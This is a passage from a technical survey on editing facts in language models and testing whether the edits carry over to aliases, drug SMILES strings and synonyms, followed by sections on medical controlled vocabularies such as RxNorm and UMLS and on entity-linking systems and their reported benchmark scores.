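Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, describe the third step as a least-squares problem with one constraint. Its solution is

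W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. For another name with key k, the edit therefore changes the value by

s × (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The number s measures how closely the other name's key resembles the edited one. It is 1 for the edited name and should be near 0 for an unrelated name. If s is 0.2 for "Jack Back", that name gets a fifth of the change, which may be too little to replace "DJ" with "boxer".

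The edit can miss an alias even if the model links both names to the same person, because the two names may end in different tokens and have different keys at that layer. The formula also implies that part of the change applies to any other musician whose key resembles Guetta's.

A failed edit is limited evidence of how a model stores facts. Even if the model learned the original fact in a form that both names share, ROME could change the answer for only one of them, because it adds a new response to that name's key.

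### Why alias scores differ so much

Several studies have edited a fact under one name and tested it under another, with very different results. The table covers ROME and MEMIT, which extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers.

| Study | Model | Editor | Edit worked under original name | New answer under alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-J (6B) | ROME | 99.2% | 37.4% |
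| | GPT-J (6B) | MEMIT | 99.2% | 27.7% |
| | GPT-NeoX-20B | ROME | 99.3% | 44.6% |
| | GPT-NeoX-20B | MEMIT | 77.3% | 31.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96% | 53% |
| | GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 55% | 22% |
| | Llama-2 7B | ROME | 99% | 73% |
| | Llama-2 7B | MEMIT | 98% | 79% |

In 2023 tests by Yao and colleagues, edits carried over to reworded questions much more often than to questions that used a new name for the subject. On GPT-J, ROME's edits worked 94.9% of the time when the question was reworded, but only 37.4% of the time when an alias or synonym replaced the subject.

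The later scores come from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, March 2026), which tested 120 edits of facts about popular subjects from RippleEdits, a benchmark for the wider effects of an edit. The models were still old.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), the original RippleEdits study, reported much better results. It tested, for instance, whether a model edited to give Prince a new sibling would also name that sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy on such questions was at least 86.8% in every setting, and MEMIT scored 100% with GPT-2 XL on the popular subjects. Cao and colleagues got 22% with the same editor and model on a sample of the same edits.

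Much of this gap probably comes from differences in which edits and questions the tests counted. Cohen and colleagues left out edits that failed under the original name, while 45% of MEMIT's edits failed in the newer test. They also left out questions that the model had answered wrongly before the edit. An alias that the model didn't recognise would usually fail this check, so the remaining aliases were mostly ones that already led to the right answer. The high scores show that an edit can spread to such aliases, but they give little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

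Cao and colleagues also introduced MEGA, which adjusts a model's hidden states as it runs, without changing its weights. With MEGA, both Llama-2 7B and GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 64% of aliases. With ROME, Llama-2 7B did so for 73% and GPT-2 XL for 53%.

These alias scores can be misleading without the success rate for the edit itself. One variant of MEGA adjusted only the feed-forward components of GPT-2 XL. It succeeded on about 2 of the 120 edits but scored 100% on aliases, so that score was probably based on only a few questions.

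A high score on aliases can also come from an edit that spreads too far. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, ordinary training of one layer changed GPT-J's answer to the edited question only 54.7% of the time, but the model gave the new answer for 73.0% of aliases. It kept its earlier answers for only 12.9% of the subject's other facts. The model may have started giving the new answer to many questions about the subject, including those unrelated to the edit.

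*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, May 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 311,142 edits in 25 subject areas. The paper plots the alias scores without giving numbers. Its combined score for generality covers aliases, rewordings, reversed questions and chains of several facts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Edited question | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 43.7% | 51.8% |
| After ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% |
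| After ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 69.0% |

After editing with ROME, the model gave many of the new answers but did not improve on the related questions. The scores before editing are high partly because, for most questions, an answer counted as correct if the right tokens were among the model's five most likely choices. The combined score also doesn't show how much of ROME's difficulty came from aliases, since following a chain of facts is harder than recognising another name.

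Some of the alias questions may be easier than they look, because the edit itself can contain the alias. One example edits the statement that "geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics)" is a branch of construction engineering, then asks about "geotechnics". This question tests whether the editor can use a link stated in the edit, while RippleEdits tests whether the model already had that link.

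### Editing a drug's use and asking by SMILES

Saadi and Wang edited a model's facts about drugs under their common names, then tested whether the changes also appeared when the drugs were given as SMILES strings. To check whether the edits spread too far, they also measured how often the new answer appeared for other molecules.

For each of four models, the researchers chose 351 to 390 drugs whose use the model could state when given the common name. They then edited the model to replace each drug's use with a false one taken from another drug. For example, an edit might make the model complete "Aspirin is primarily used to treat" with an unrelated condition. They tested each edit separately and restored the original weights afterwards.

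The measure of specific transfer is

T_specific = T_SMILES − T_leak

T_SMILES is how often the model gives the new use when the prompt contains the edited drug's SMILES string. T_leak is how often it gives that use for other drugs. The table shows the results for ROME and for fine-tuning, which here means up to 25 steps of ordinary training on part of one layer.

| Model | Editor | New use by SMILES | New use for other drugs | Specific transfer, in points (95% interval) | New use by common name |
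|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | ROME | 22.1% | 19.8% | +2.3 (−0.9 to 5.5) | 52.2% |
| | Fine-tuning | 1.8% | 2.1% | −0.3 (−1.6 to 1.2) | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 4.4% | 4.9% | −0.5 (−2.4 to 1.4) | 17.9% |
| | Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 8.0% | +3.5 (0.9 to 6.3) | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 4.0% | 7.4% | −3.4 (−5.7 to −0.9) | 47.9% |
| | Fine-tuning | 5.4% | 7.3% | −1.9 (−4.4 to 0.8) | 34.5% |
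| Llama 3.1 8B | ROME | 21.1% | 8.1% | +13.0 (9.2 to 16.9) | 44.2% |
| | Fine-tuning | 12.6% | 11.4% | +1.2 (−1.6 to 4.1) | 38.3% |

Six of the eight combinations showed no reliable specific transfer. Most of ROME's apparent transfer in ChemDFM-v2.0-14B was leakage, since the model gave the new use almost as often for other drugs. Without subtracting this leakage, ROME would seem to work slightly better on ChemDFM-v2.0-14B than on Llama 3.1 8B.

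Many edits failed even under the common name, so Saadi and Wang repeated the analysis using only the successful edits. The same two combinations stood out, with specific transfer rising to 26.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B with ROME and to 10.8 points for Qwen2.5-14B with fine-tuning. Even Llama with ROME gave the new use for only 66 of 172 successful edits when the drug was identified by its SMILES string.

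The measure of leakage is weak because the prompts used common names for the other drugs, with the same sentence wording as the edit, but SMILES for the edited drug. An edit may leak more readily into a sentence with the same wording, which would explain how Qwen2.5-7B with ROME scored below zero. Scores could also be too high. If ROME made Llama 3.1 8B give the new use for many different SMILES strings, some of its 13 points would be leakage. Asking about the other drugs by SMILES would settle this.

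Some edits also failed when the wording around the name changed. ROME made 168 successful edits to Qwen2.5-7B, but when the prompt gave the SMILES string followed by the common name, the model produced the new use for only about 38 of them. The prompt included the edited name, so a missing link between names can't explain these failures. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B produced the new use for about three quarters of its successful ROME edits.

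Saadi and Wang conclude that changing a fact does not reliably enable a model to recall it from another name. The results support this, but the test was hard because the models could rarely state a drug's use from SMILES even before editing. RippleEdits excluded most cases of that kind. A fairer comparison would follow the RippleEdits rule by editing only drugs whose original use the model can already state from SMILES. For ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, that would leave fewer than 20 of the 896 molecules.

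## Controlled vocabularies and their lists of synonyms

A language model has to learn from text that Advil is ibuprofen, and it may not use that link when a question depends on it. A controlled vocabulary stores such links explicitly in a maintained list of concepts, each with an identifier, a preferred term and synonyms. Researchers often take the aliases for name-swapping tests from these lists, as Gallifant and colleagues did with drug names from RxNorm.

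### Why one name is not enough

Early computer systems often required users to type the exact word a designer had chosen for a command or a file. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people choose spontaneously in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, two people favoured the same word for the same thing less than 20% of the time.

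A designer's choice of word is only one person's choice, so if a system accepts only that word, most people's first attempts will fail. Furnas and colleagues put the failure rate at 80–90% in many common situations. They proposed "unlimited aliasing", in which the system accepts any word that people use for the thing. In simulations and experiments, they found that rich lists of aliases could make success three to five times as likely. Longer lists include more words that fit several things, so some lists also had weights for how likely a word was to mean each thing.

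### The common design

Medical vocabularies apply the same idea to diseases and drugs. RxNorm, which the US National Library of Medicine produces, has the four usual parts.

- **An identifier.** Tablets with 250 mg of naproxen, a painkiller, have the code 198013. The number doesn't describe the drug, so editors can change the name without changing the code.
- **A preferred term.** RxNorm's editors build it by rule from the ingredient, strength and form, as in "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet".
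- **Synonyms.** These are the names that hospitals, drug companies and other sources use for the same concept, such as "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD".
- **Links to other concepts.** "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet" is a kind of "Naproxen Oral Tablet", which is a broader concept with its own code.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Technical Documentation*, editors never reuse a retired code. A code in an old patient record therefore can't later refer to a different drug.

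### From Prozac to fluoxetine

The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Term Types (TTY)* includes the example of Prozac, a brand of the antidepressant fluoxetine. RxNorm has separate concepts for the brand, the ingredient and the products that contain it.

| Type of concept | Preferred term |
|---|---|
| Brand name | Prozac |
| Branded drug | Fluoxetine 4 MG/ML Oral Solution [Prozac] |
| Generic drug | Fluoxetine 4 MG/ML Oral Solution |
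| Ingredient | Fluoxetine |
| Precise ingredient | Fluoxetine Hydrochloride |

The lookup pages *RxNorm 58827* and *RxNorm 4493* give the codes for Prozac and fluoxetine. RxNorm lists "Prozac 4 MG/ML Oral Solution" as a synonym of the branded drug in the table, but it links "Prozac" to "fluoxetine" as a trade name, not a synonym. A test built only from RxNorm's synonyms would therefore miss the swap between brand and generic names that RABBITS tested.

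Following the links can also pair names that aren't synonyms. The National Library of Medicine's *RXNORM Source Information* lists "Advil Sinus Congestion and Pain" as a trade name of ibuprofen, but that product also contains a decongestant, so a question about side effects could have different correct answers for the two names. Test builders can remove combination products by using the RxNorm field that records whether a brand has a single ingredient.

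A brand with one ingredient can still need its own entry. Zyban and the antidepressant Wellbutrin both contain bupropion, but doctors prescribe Zyban to help people stop smoking. RxNorm normally distinguishes generic drugs only by ingredient, strength and form. Users of prescribing systems needed a further distinction in some cases, so the library adds "Smoking Cessation" to the full name of products like Zyban and gives them their own codes. A name-swapping test has the same problem with Revatio and Viagra, which share an ingredient but have different uses.

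The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Release Notes* (2026) for June 1 count 14,641 active ingredients, 5,109 active brand names and 6,769 obsolete brand names. The obsolete names may be common in older text that models learned from.

### Breast cancer in several vocabularies

Different groups built medical vocabularies for different purposes, so one disease can have several codes. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) lists four for breast cancer.

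| Vocabulary | Main use | Name | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeSH | Indexing medical articles | Breast Neoplasms | D001943 |
| ICD-10 | Health statistics and billing | Malignant neoplasm of breast | C50 |
| NCI Thesaurus | Cancer research | Breast carcinoma | C4872 |
| OMIM | Cataloguing genes and genetic disorders | Breast cancer | 114480 |

In MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), "breast cancer" is one of the terms that lead to the heading "Breast Neoplasms". The heading is the preferred term because it suits indexers, but most patients would use the alias. Models may therefore do better with some of the aliases in a test that treats MeSH's headings as canonical names.

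SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for patient records. Its main parts include separate tables for concepts, descriptions and relationships, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT November 2025 International Edition* (2025). The descriptions are names for the concepts. "Breast cancer" and "malignant tumour of breast" can be two rows in the description table that point to one concept, and the relationship table links that concept to broader ones, such as cancer in general. SNOMED CT also has mappings to ICD codes.

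The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) joins these vocabularies. Its main component, the Metathesaurus, puts names from different vocabularies under a shared concept with its own identifier. A program can use a MeSH code to find the UMLS concept and then the matching SNOMED CT code, but only if editors have put both names under the same concept. The National Library of Medicine takes essentially all UMLS concepts from the source vocabularies and mainly adds links between synonyms, so a disease missing from every source will generally be missing from the UMLS too.

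The first UMLS release of 2026 has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies (National Library of Medicine, 2026). That is about five names per concept, but many are translations or repeats. In the National Library of Medicine's *Official Counts* (2024), 62% of the names were English, or about three per concept. That release had 16.7 million names but only 13.8 million different strings, because several vocabularies can contain the same string.

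### Synonyms that are only close

The four names for breast cancer do not mean exactly the same thing. A neoplasm is any abnormal growth, including a benign one. A malignant neoplasm is a cancer, and a carcinoma is a cancer that starts in the cells lining an organ or its ducts, so a few rare breast cancers are not carcinomas. Someone searching for articles about breast cancer probably wants results that use any of these names, so it makes sense for MeSH to group them. But a model asked whether a breast neoplasm is always cancer should say no, even though the answer for "breast cancer" is yes.

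Names that RxNorm treats as synonyms can also refer to different substances. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* puts "NAPROXEN SODIUM 250 mg ORAL TABLET [Naproxen]" in the same concept as plain naproxen tablets, because the names have "the same meaning at a certain level of abstraction". Both drugs relieve pain, but naproxen sodium is a salt of naproxen, and its sodium can matter to a patient on a low-salt diet. For ingredients, however, RxNorm separates a drug from its salts, as with fluoxetine and fluoxetine hydrochloride, so whether two names are synonyms depends on the kind of concept.

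Wikidata, the source of the facts in RedirectQA, has a looser list. Each item has a number, a main label in each language and a field called "also known as". Volunteers fill in this field, largely to help people find the item in searches. It can hold a birth name, an abbreviation or an old title, but it doesn't indicate which of these an alias is. Wikipedia's redirect categories do supply this information, which made them useful to Nishida and colleagues.

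### False splits and false merges

Editors who decide whether two records refer to the same thing can make a false split, which gives one thing several unconnected records, or a false merge, which puts different things in one record. Kokash and colleagues explain that if a database has four separate records for breast cancer, a search for drugs linked to one of them will miss drugs linked to the other three. A false merge creates incorrect facts, which spread to any search or model that uses the database.

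Kokash and colleagues treat the four breast cancer records as a single disease. Merging them would make the search complete, but could attach facts about benign growths to cancer. A link from the broader concept to the narrower one would keep the search complete without mixing up the facts, if the search program follows it.

They recommend this approach for the gene TP53. Its codes in two gene databases, 7157 and ENSG00000141510, refer to the same gene and belong in one record. P04637 refers to the protein that the gene encodes, so it should have a separate record linked to the gene. Saadi and Wang used "TP53" and "P04637" as two names for one protein. This is reasonable for a question about where in the cell the protein is found, since biologists often use a gene's symbol for its protein. The two names would not be interchangeable in a question about which chromosome the gene is on.

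RxNorm's editors correct both kinds of mistake. When they discover that two codes refer to the same concept, they keep one and retire the other. More rarely, they split a concept in two. Neither solution works for names that are too vague, such as "Flovent Diskus, 100 mcg inhalation powder", which can refer to an inhaler with 28 doses or one with 60. The National Library of Medicine makes two numbered copies of this name, puts each under the code for one size, and keeps the original under a more general code.

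### Estimating how many synonyms are missing

In *Quantifying the Impact and Extent of Undocumented Biomedical Synonymy*, Blair, Wang and colleagues (2014) estimated the number of unrecorded synonyms by adapting a method from ecology. Ecologists use the overlap between separate samples to estimate how many species they have not yet seen.

Suppose one vocabulary has 100 synonyms, another has 80, and 20 are in both. The second vocabulary contains 20% of the synonyms in the first. If the two were compiled independently, it probably contains about 20% of all synonyms, which gives a total of 80/0.2, or 400. The two lists contain 160 different synonyms, so about 240 are missing from both.

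Real vocabularies aren't independent, and some synonyms are easier to find than others. The researchers therefore sorted concepts and their synonyms into classes, each with its own rate of discovery in each vocabulary. If λₖ is the rate for a synonym in vocabulary k, the chance that all K vocabularies miss it is

P(missing from all) = e^−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)

With 14 vocabularies and a rate of 0.05 in each, this is e^−0.7, or about 50%. The researchers fitted the rates to the overlaps they observed in the UMLS, then estimated what was missing.

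| | Diseases | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabularies | 14 | 11 |
| Recorded concepts | 59,265 | 122,266 |
| Recorded names, including preferred terms | 127,431 | 198,270 |
| Estimated share of concepts missing | 60% | 95% |
| Estimated share of synonyms missing | 90% | 99% |

Many of the missing synonyms, including nearly half of those for diseases, belong to concepts that are also missing from the vocabularies. The rest of the missing disease synonyms still imply that the vocabularies lacked more than 80% of the synonyms for the diseases they included.

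These estimates are much less certain than the counts. Vocabularies with different purposes may overlap little even if few synonyms are missing, and the classes can only partly correct for this. Sources also format names differently, as the naproxen examples show. If two formats of the same name counted as two synonyms, the overlap would look too small and the estimate would be too high. The UMLS has also grown a great deal since 2014.

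To check the method, the researchers applied it to nine general English thesauruses and estimated that 93% of near-synonyms were missing. They then paid online workers to suggest synonyms for 300 words that had no entry, and other workers to judge the suggestions. For less than $500, they got 707 good pairs covering 214 of the words. This confirms that missing synonyms are easy to find, but it doesn't confirm the 93% estimate. Some pairs were only loosely matched, such as "unhealthily" and "badly", which would be poor substitutes for each other in a factual question.

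### The effect on matching disease names

Blair and colleagues also measured how much the recorded synonyms help programs match disease names in medical abstracts to UMLS concepts. They tested four programs, first with all the synonyms and then with only the preferred terms. Synonyms accounted for between 23% and 38% of the correct matches, depending on the program and the set of test names. Adding synonyms did not reduce the programs' precision.

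This probably understates the value of a full list of aliases, because the researchers had already expanded the abbreviations in the text, and initialisms were among the hardest aliases for the models in RedirectQA.

They also looked at why MetaMap, a widely used program, made mistakes. Missing synonyms caused 14% of its errors on one set of names and 34% on the other, while ambiguous names caused 26% and 38%. The figures for missing synonyms are better evidence of a practical problem than the estimate that 90% of disease synonyms are missing, since many of those may be too rare to matter. The researchers consider 14% and 34% minimums, because they could attribute an error to a missing synonym only if the person checking it recognised a synonym that the whole UMLS lacked.

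### What a test inherits from its list

A test of name consistency can include only the aliases in its source. Editors are more likely to record common aliases than rare ones, and models tend to do better with common names. Retention measured on recorded aliases may therefore be higher than retention on all the names people use. Strings that no patient would type can lower measured retention. One of RxNorm's source names is "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET", and a model that fails on it may still handle ordinary names well. Blair and colleagues filtered out names in machine formats before their analysis.

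Missing synonyms in an answer key also cause right answers to be marked wrong. A false split, where a vocabulary has separate records for the same concept, can do the same in a multiple-choice test. If the right answer is "breast carcinoma" and the program that builds the test takes wrong options from other records, it may choose "malignant neoplasm of breast". A model that picked this option would lose a mark for a reasonable answer.

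False merges make a model look less consistent than it is. A larger test doesn't fix this, because the extra pairs come from the same faulty records.

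## How entity linking matches a name to a record

Even when a vocabulary lists every name for a drug, a program still has to match each name in a text to the right record. This task is called entity linking, and the program is called a linker. A correct match lets a program look up the same facts whichever name the text used.

### From a sentence to a record

*LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) uses the example sentence "France hosted the 2024 Olympics in Paris." Its example database has records for France, the city of Paris and Émile Zola's novel *Paris*. A linker matches "Paris" to a record in three or four steps.

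1. It finds the name in the text. An occurrence of a name is a mention. Many tests skip this step by marking the mentions in advance.
2. It lists candidate records, here the city and the novel.
3. It chooses among them by context. A novel can't host the Olympics, so the city fits better.
4. If no candidate fits, it should give that as its answer. This would be right for a sentence about a person called Paris, who has no record in this database.

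An unfamiliar alias usually causes trouble at step 2. If the sentence used "the City of Light" and the search didn't connect that name to the city, the right record would be missing from the list, and step 3 could not recover it. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this failure from the case where the database has no record. The first can be fixed with a better search or an extra alias, but the second requires a new record.

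### Alias tables

A simple way to list candidates is to keep a table of names and the records each one can refer to. The table often includes a prior probability for each record, which is the share of the name's occurrences that refer to it.

If Wikipedia's editors had linked the word "Paris" 1,000 times, including 960 times to the city, the city's prior probability would be 0.96. The linker then adjusts for context, for example by favouring records related to other entities in the text.

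If an alias is missing from the table, the linker finds no candidate records for it. *OpenTapioca* (Delpeuch, 2019) describes a linker that uses only the names in Wikidata. At the time, Wikidata listed "Trump" as an alias for Donald Trump but didn't list "Cameron" for David Cameron. Wikidata's guidelines also discourage editors from adding common misspellings, so lookups in such a table would fail for many of the typical errors in RedirectQA.

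Wikidata doesn't record how often people use "USA" for the country and how often for the United States Army. OpenTapioca therefore estimates the prior from the popularity of each record and how common the phrase is. Its main advantage is that anyone can add a missing alias to Wikidata and the linker will recognise it within seconds.

### Encoders and lists of synonyms

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers. BLINK, a widely used linker from 2020, uses encoders to make one vector from the mention and its sentence and another from each record's title and description. It scores each record by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Since the records' vectors don't depend on the sentence, the linker can calculate them in advance.

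An encoder gives every alias a vector, even one it has never seen, so it always finds some candidates, but whether they include the right one depends on the alias. Spelling variants are again the easy case. *Probing Large Language Models for Scientific Synonyms* (Thießen, D’Souza and Stocker, 2023) gives a harder one, "P70 S6KA" for "52 kDa ribosomal protein S6 kinase", a pairing that an encoder would have to learn.

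Lists of synonyms are one way to teach such pairs. Sung, Jeon and colleagues (2020), in *Biomedical Entity Representations with Synonym Marginalization*, used them to train a linker called BioSyn. They point out that "motrin" and "ibuprofen" share a MeSH code but look nothing alike, while "dystrophinopathy" and "bestrophinopathy" look alike but are different diseases. BioSyn therefore compares a mention m with each listed name n in two ways:

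S(m, n) = S_dense(m, n) + λ × S_sparse(m, n)

S_sparse compares single letters and pairs of letters. S_dense compares vectors from BioBERT, a version of BERT for medical text. BioSyn learns the weight λ. The linker returns the record that the highest-scoring name belongs to.

During training, BioSyn converts the scores of 20 candidate names into probabilities:

P(n | m) = e^S(m, n) / Σ e^S(m, n′)

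The sum covers all 20 names. The training loss for a mention is then

Loss = −log (sum of P(n | m) over the names that belong to the right record)

In an invented example, the candidates for "motrin" are "ibuprofen" with probability 0.2, "advil" with 0.3 and "motilin", a hormone, with 0.5. The first two belong to the right record, so their probabilities are added to give 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Training can lower the loss by raising the probability of either name, so nobody has to decide which synonym "motrin" should match.

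BioSyn also updates its candidate names during training. For "prostate carcinomas", the initial candidates, matched by spelling, included "teratocarcinomas" and "pancreatic carcinomas". After five rounds of training, the top ten candidates all meant prostate cancer.

BioSyn linked 91.1% to 96.6% of mentions to the right record on four medical tests. When it used only the spelling score, it was still right for 87.6% to 95.9%, so most of the names in these tests must have looked like a name in the list. On one set of disease names, the largest group of errors (25 of 85) involved mentions that looked very different from every listed synonym of the right record. For example, BioSyn linked "hypomania" to "hypodermyiasis" instead of "mood disorders".

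*Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations* (Liu, Shareghi and colleagues, 2020) introduced SapBERT, a method that trains an encoder on about 11.8 million synonym pairs from the whole UMLS. SapBERT treats a drug's brand names as synonyms, so it can learn that "Plaquenil" and "HCQ" both mean hydroxychloroquine.

Most of the pairs are easy because the names look alike. SapBERT concentrates on the hard ones by comparing three names at a time: a name a, another name p for the same concept, and a name n for a different concept. It trains on them only if

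distance(a, p) ≥ distance(a, n) + margin

The wrong name, n, has to be closer to a than the right name, p, is. Training then pulls a and p together and pushes n away. Without this filter, accuracy on a set of health terms from social media fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

SapBERT raised the accuracy of PubMedBERT, another medical encoder, from 77.8% to 92.0% on disease names in research articles. Accuracy was lower on the main test with social media terms, where it rose from 46.8% to 65.9%. Patients describe conditions in words that vocabularies often leave out. The higher score on research articles may also be partly due to overlap with the training data, since the UMLS includes the vocabularies behind that test and some of the mentions were probably among the training pairs.

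### Writing out the record's name

Instead of comparing vectors, GENRE generates the title of the right record one token at a time. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, define a record's score as

score(e | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_N | y₁, …, y_N₋₁, x)

where x is the text with the mention marked and y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the title. At each step, GENRE can choose only tokens that continue a real title. After "Paris (", for example, it could continue with "novel" but not with a word that would create a non-existent record.

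The table compares GENRE with BLINK according to how closely the mention matched the title. The last column is for a version of GENRE that generated a numeric code instead of a title.

| Mention and title | Mentions | BLINK | GENRE | GENRE with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1,543 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 76.0% |
| Partly the same | 1,531 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 63.8% |
| Nothing in common | 322 | 49.4% | 59.9% | 55.0% |

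GENRE got 40% of the mentions wrong when the name had nothing in common with the title. Some of these aliases weren't new to it, because its training data included 9 million links from Wikipedia. GENRE has to use its weights and the surrounding text to match an alias like "Jack Back" to "David Guetta", so it depends on the same kind of learned association that Pythia-12B seemed to lack.

De Cao and colleagues also tested GENRE on mentions of 50 Wikipedia articles that were newer than its training data. They added only the titles to its list. GENRE linked all 19 mentions that were identical to a title, but only 14 of the other 31.

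### Linkers built on large language models

Many recent linkers use a search program to list the candidates and a large language model to choose among them. Polat and colleagues gave the language model 16 candidates with short descriptions and allowed it to answer "None of the candidates". They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B without extra training, along with two smaller models that they trained on 1,000 examples.

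On ZELDA, a collection of tests from news, web pages and social media, the best earlier F1 score was 82.3. A simple keyword search followed by a language model scored 86.3, and replacing the keyword search with a trained encoder raised this to 88.5. A language model can evidently make up for much of the weakness of a simple search, as long as the search results include the right record.

The keyword system scored 90.7 when the researchers also gave credit for answering "none" if the right record was missing from the list. This figure is easy to misread. The formula is

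F1 = (right links + right "none" answers) / (right links + right "none" answers + ½ × errors)

Each error counts only half, so a score of 90.7 means that the linker handled about 83% of mentions correctly.

LELA, the linker by Haffoudhi and colleagues, adds a ranking step between searching for candidate records and choosing one. A smaller model scores each candidate by how much more likely it is to answer "yes" than "no" when asked whether the record matches the mention. A reasoning model then chooses from the top ten candidates ten times, and LELA uses the most common answer.

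ZESHEL tests entity linking on fan sites about subjects such as *Star Trek* and Lego. LELA scored 83.1% on it with Magistral Small, an open reasoning model from 2025, and 68.0% with the much smaller Qwen3-4B. BLINK scored 74.3% and GENRE scored 47.1%. None of the three systems was trained on these sites or similar ones.

These scores leave out the failures at step 2. ZESHEL provides a list of candidates for each mention, but the list includes the right record for only 68% of mentions, and the scores cover only those. LELA's score of 83.1% therefore means that it links roughly 57% of all mentions correctly.

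LELA was much worse at detecting when no record fits a mention. In a test on job skills, 813 of the 1,824 mentions had no matching record.

| Linker | Right when a record exists | Right when none exists | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no record" | 0% | 100% | 44.6% |
| BLINK, trained on this vocabulary | 41.4% | 1.4% | 23.6% |
| LELA with Magistral Small | 43.9% | 5.4% | 26.8% |
| LELA with Qwen3-30B-A3B and keyword search | 39.6% | 39.1% | 39.4% |

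Magistral Small almost always picked a record, even when none was right. Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected every record more often, with little loss of accuracy on mentions that had a correct one. But a program that always rejected every record would have scored higher overall than either model.

A language model can also help at step 2. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) combines a language model's interpretation of the mentions with searches by BLINK, and merges two lists of up to ten candidates each. The language model can improve the search by suggesting a more familiar name, but only if it recognises the alias.

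### Training on half of the synonyms

In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the record's code directly instead of choosing from a list of candidates. The codes come from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of 17,066 signs and symptoms that doctors use to describe rare diseases. "Hearing impairment", for example, is HP:0000365.

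They trained one version of Llama 2 7B on only the standard names and their codes, and another on those plus half of each concept's synonyms. They compared both with a keyword index that returns the best match among records sharing at least one word with the query.

| Names in the test | Trained on standard names | Trained on half of the synonyms too | Keyword index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the HPO synonyms | 11.2% | 92.7% | not tested |
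| Names from SNOMED CT | 3.7% | 24.8% | 39.6% |
| Everyday terms written by GPT-3.5 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 26.5% |
| Standard names with one wrong letter | 10.2% | 36.1% | 45.0% |

The first row suggests that seeing a few synonyms teaches a model to recognise the rest. However, splitting each concept's synonyms in half can put nearly identical names in both halves. The synonyms of "Hearing impairment" include "Hypacusis" and "Hypoacusis", which differ by one letter. Wang and colleagues kept the test synonyms out of the training data but did not measure how similar the two halves were.

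The HPO's list of synonyms for this concept includes "Hearing impairment", which is also its standard name. Exact repeats like this can't explain much of the 92.7%, because the version trained on standard names would also have got them right, and it scored only 11.2%.

Near-repeats are a better explanation, but similar spelling was often not enough, since the version trained on synonyms got only 36.1% right when a single letter was wrong. Perhaps synonyms that share whole words are easier than misspellings, which change how the model splits a word into tokens. Researchers could test this by keeping all similar names on the same side of the train-test split, as *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did with place names.

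The SNOMED CT names are a better test of unfamiliar aliases, and the model did worse than the index on them. The index had an advantage because it contained all of the HPO synonyms, while the model was trained on only half. Many SNOMED CT names also contain a hyphen, as in "Kidney - Abnormal", and removing the hyphens raised the model's accuracy by about 5%.

When a model writes a code digit by digit, one wrong digit can produce the code for a different condition. The models' wrong codes usually differed from the correct ones in only the last one or two digits. GPT-3.5, which got about 20% of the codes right without extra training, gave HP:0012824 for "arterial dilation", but that code means "Severity". Allowing only real codes, as GENRE does with titles, would prevent invented codes but wouldn't catch this mistake, because the code exists.

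### Adding an alias after training

Li and colleagues built a linker for LinkedIn's people search, which has to match phrases like "SLC" to places like Salt Lake City. They trained its encoder, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on place names and aliases. They also tested the encoder on 860,582 aliases from GeoNames, a public database of places, and compared it with a program that matches sequences of three to five characters. The table gives the share of aliases for which each method ranked the right place first.

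| Overlap in character sequences | Share of aliases | Character matching | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Up to 25% | 23.5% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 25% to 50% | 28.1% | 11.8% | 16.3% |
| Over 50% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 26.4% |

All the scores are low, partly because 29.5% of the aliases can refer to several places and only one place counted as correct. Even so, the encoder found hardly any of the aliases that look nothing like the names in the record. For those, someone has to specify what the alias refers to.

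The researchers compared two ways to add an alias without retraining the model. One puts the alias in a table that the linker checks for an exact match. The other adds it to the "Also Known As" field in the place's record and recalculates that record's vector. They tested both with tens of thousands of aliases that had appeared in neither the training data nor the records.

| | Exact table, before and after | Record's text, before and after |
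|---|---|---|
| Right place first, by alias | 2.2% → 93.7% | 18.2% → 64.4% |
| Right place in the top five, by alias | 2.8% → 99.5% | 28.7% → 76.6% |
| Right place in the top five, by main name | 98.4% → 98.2% | 98.1% → 96.0% |

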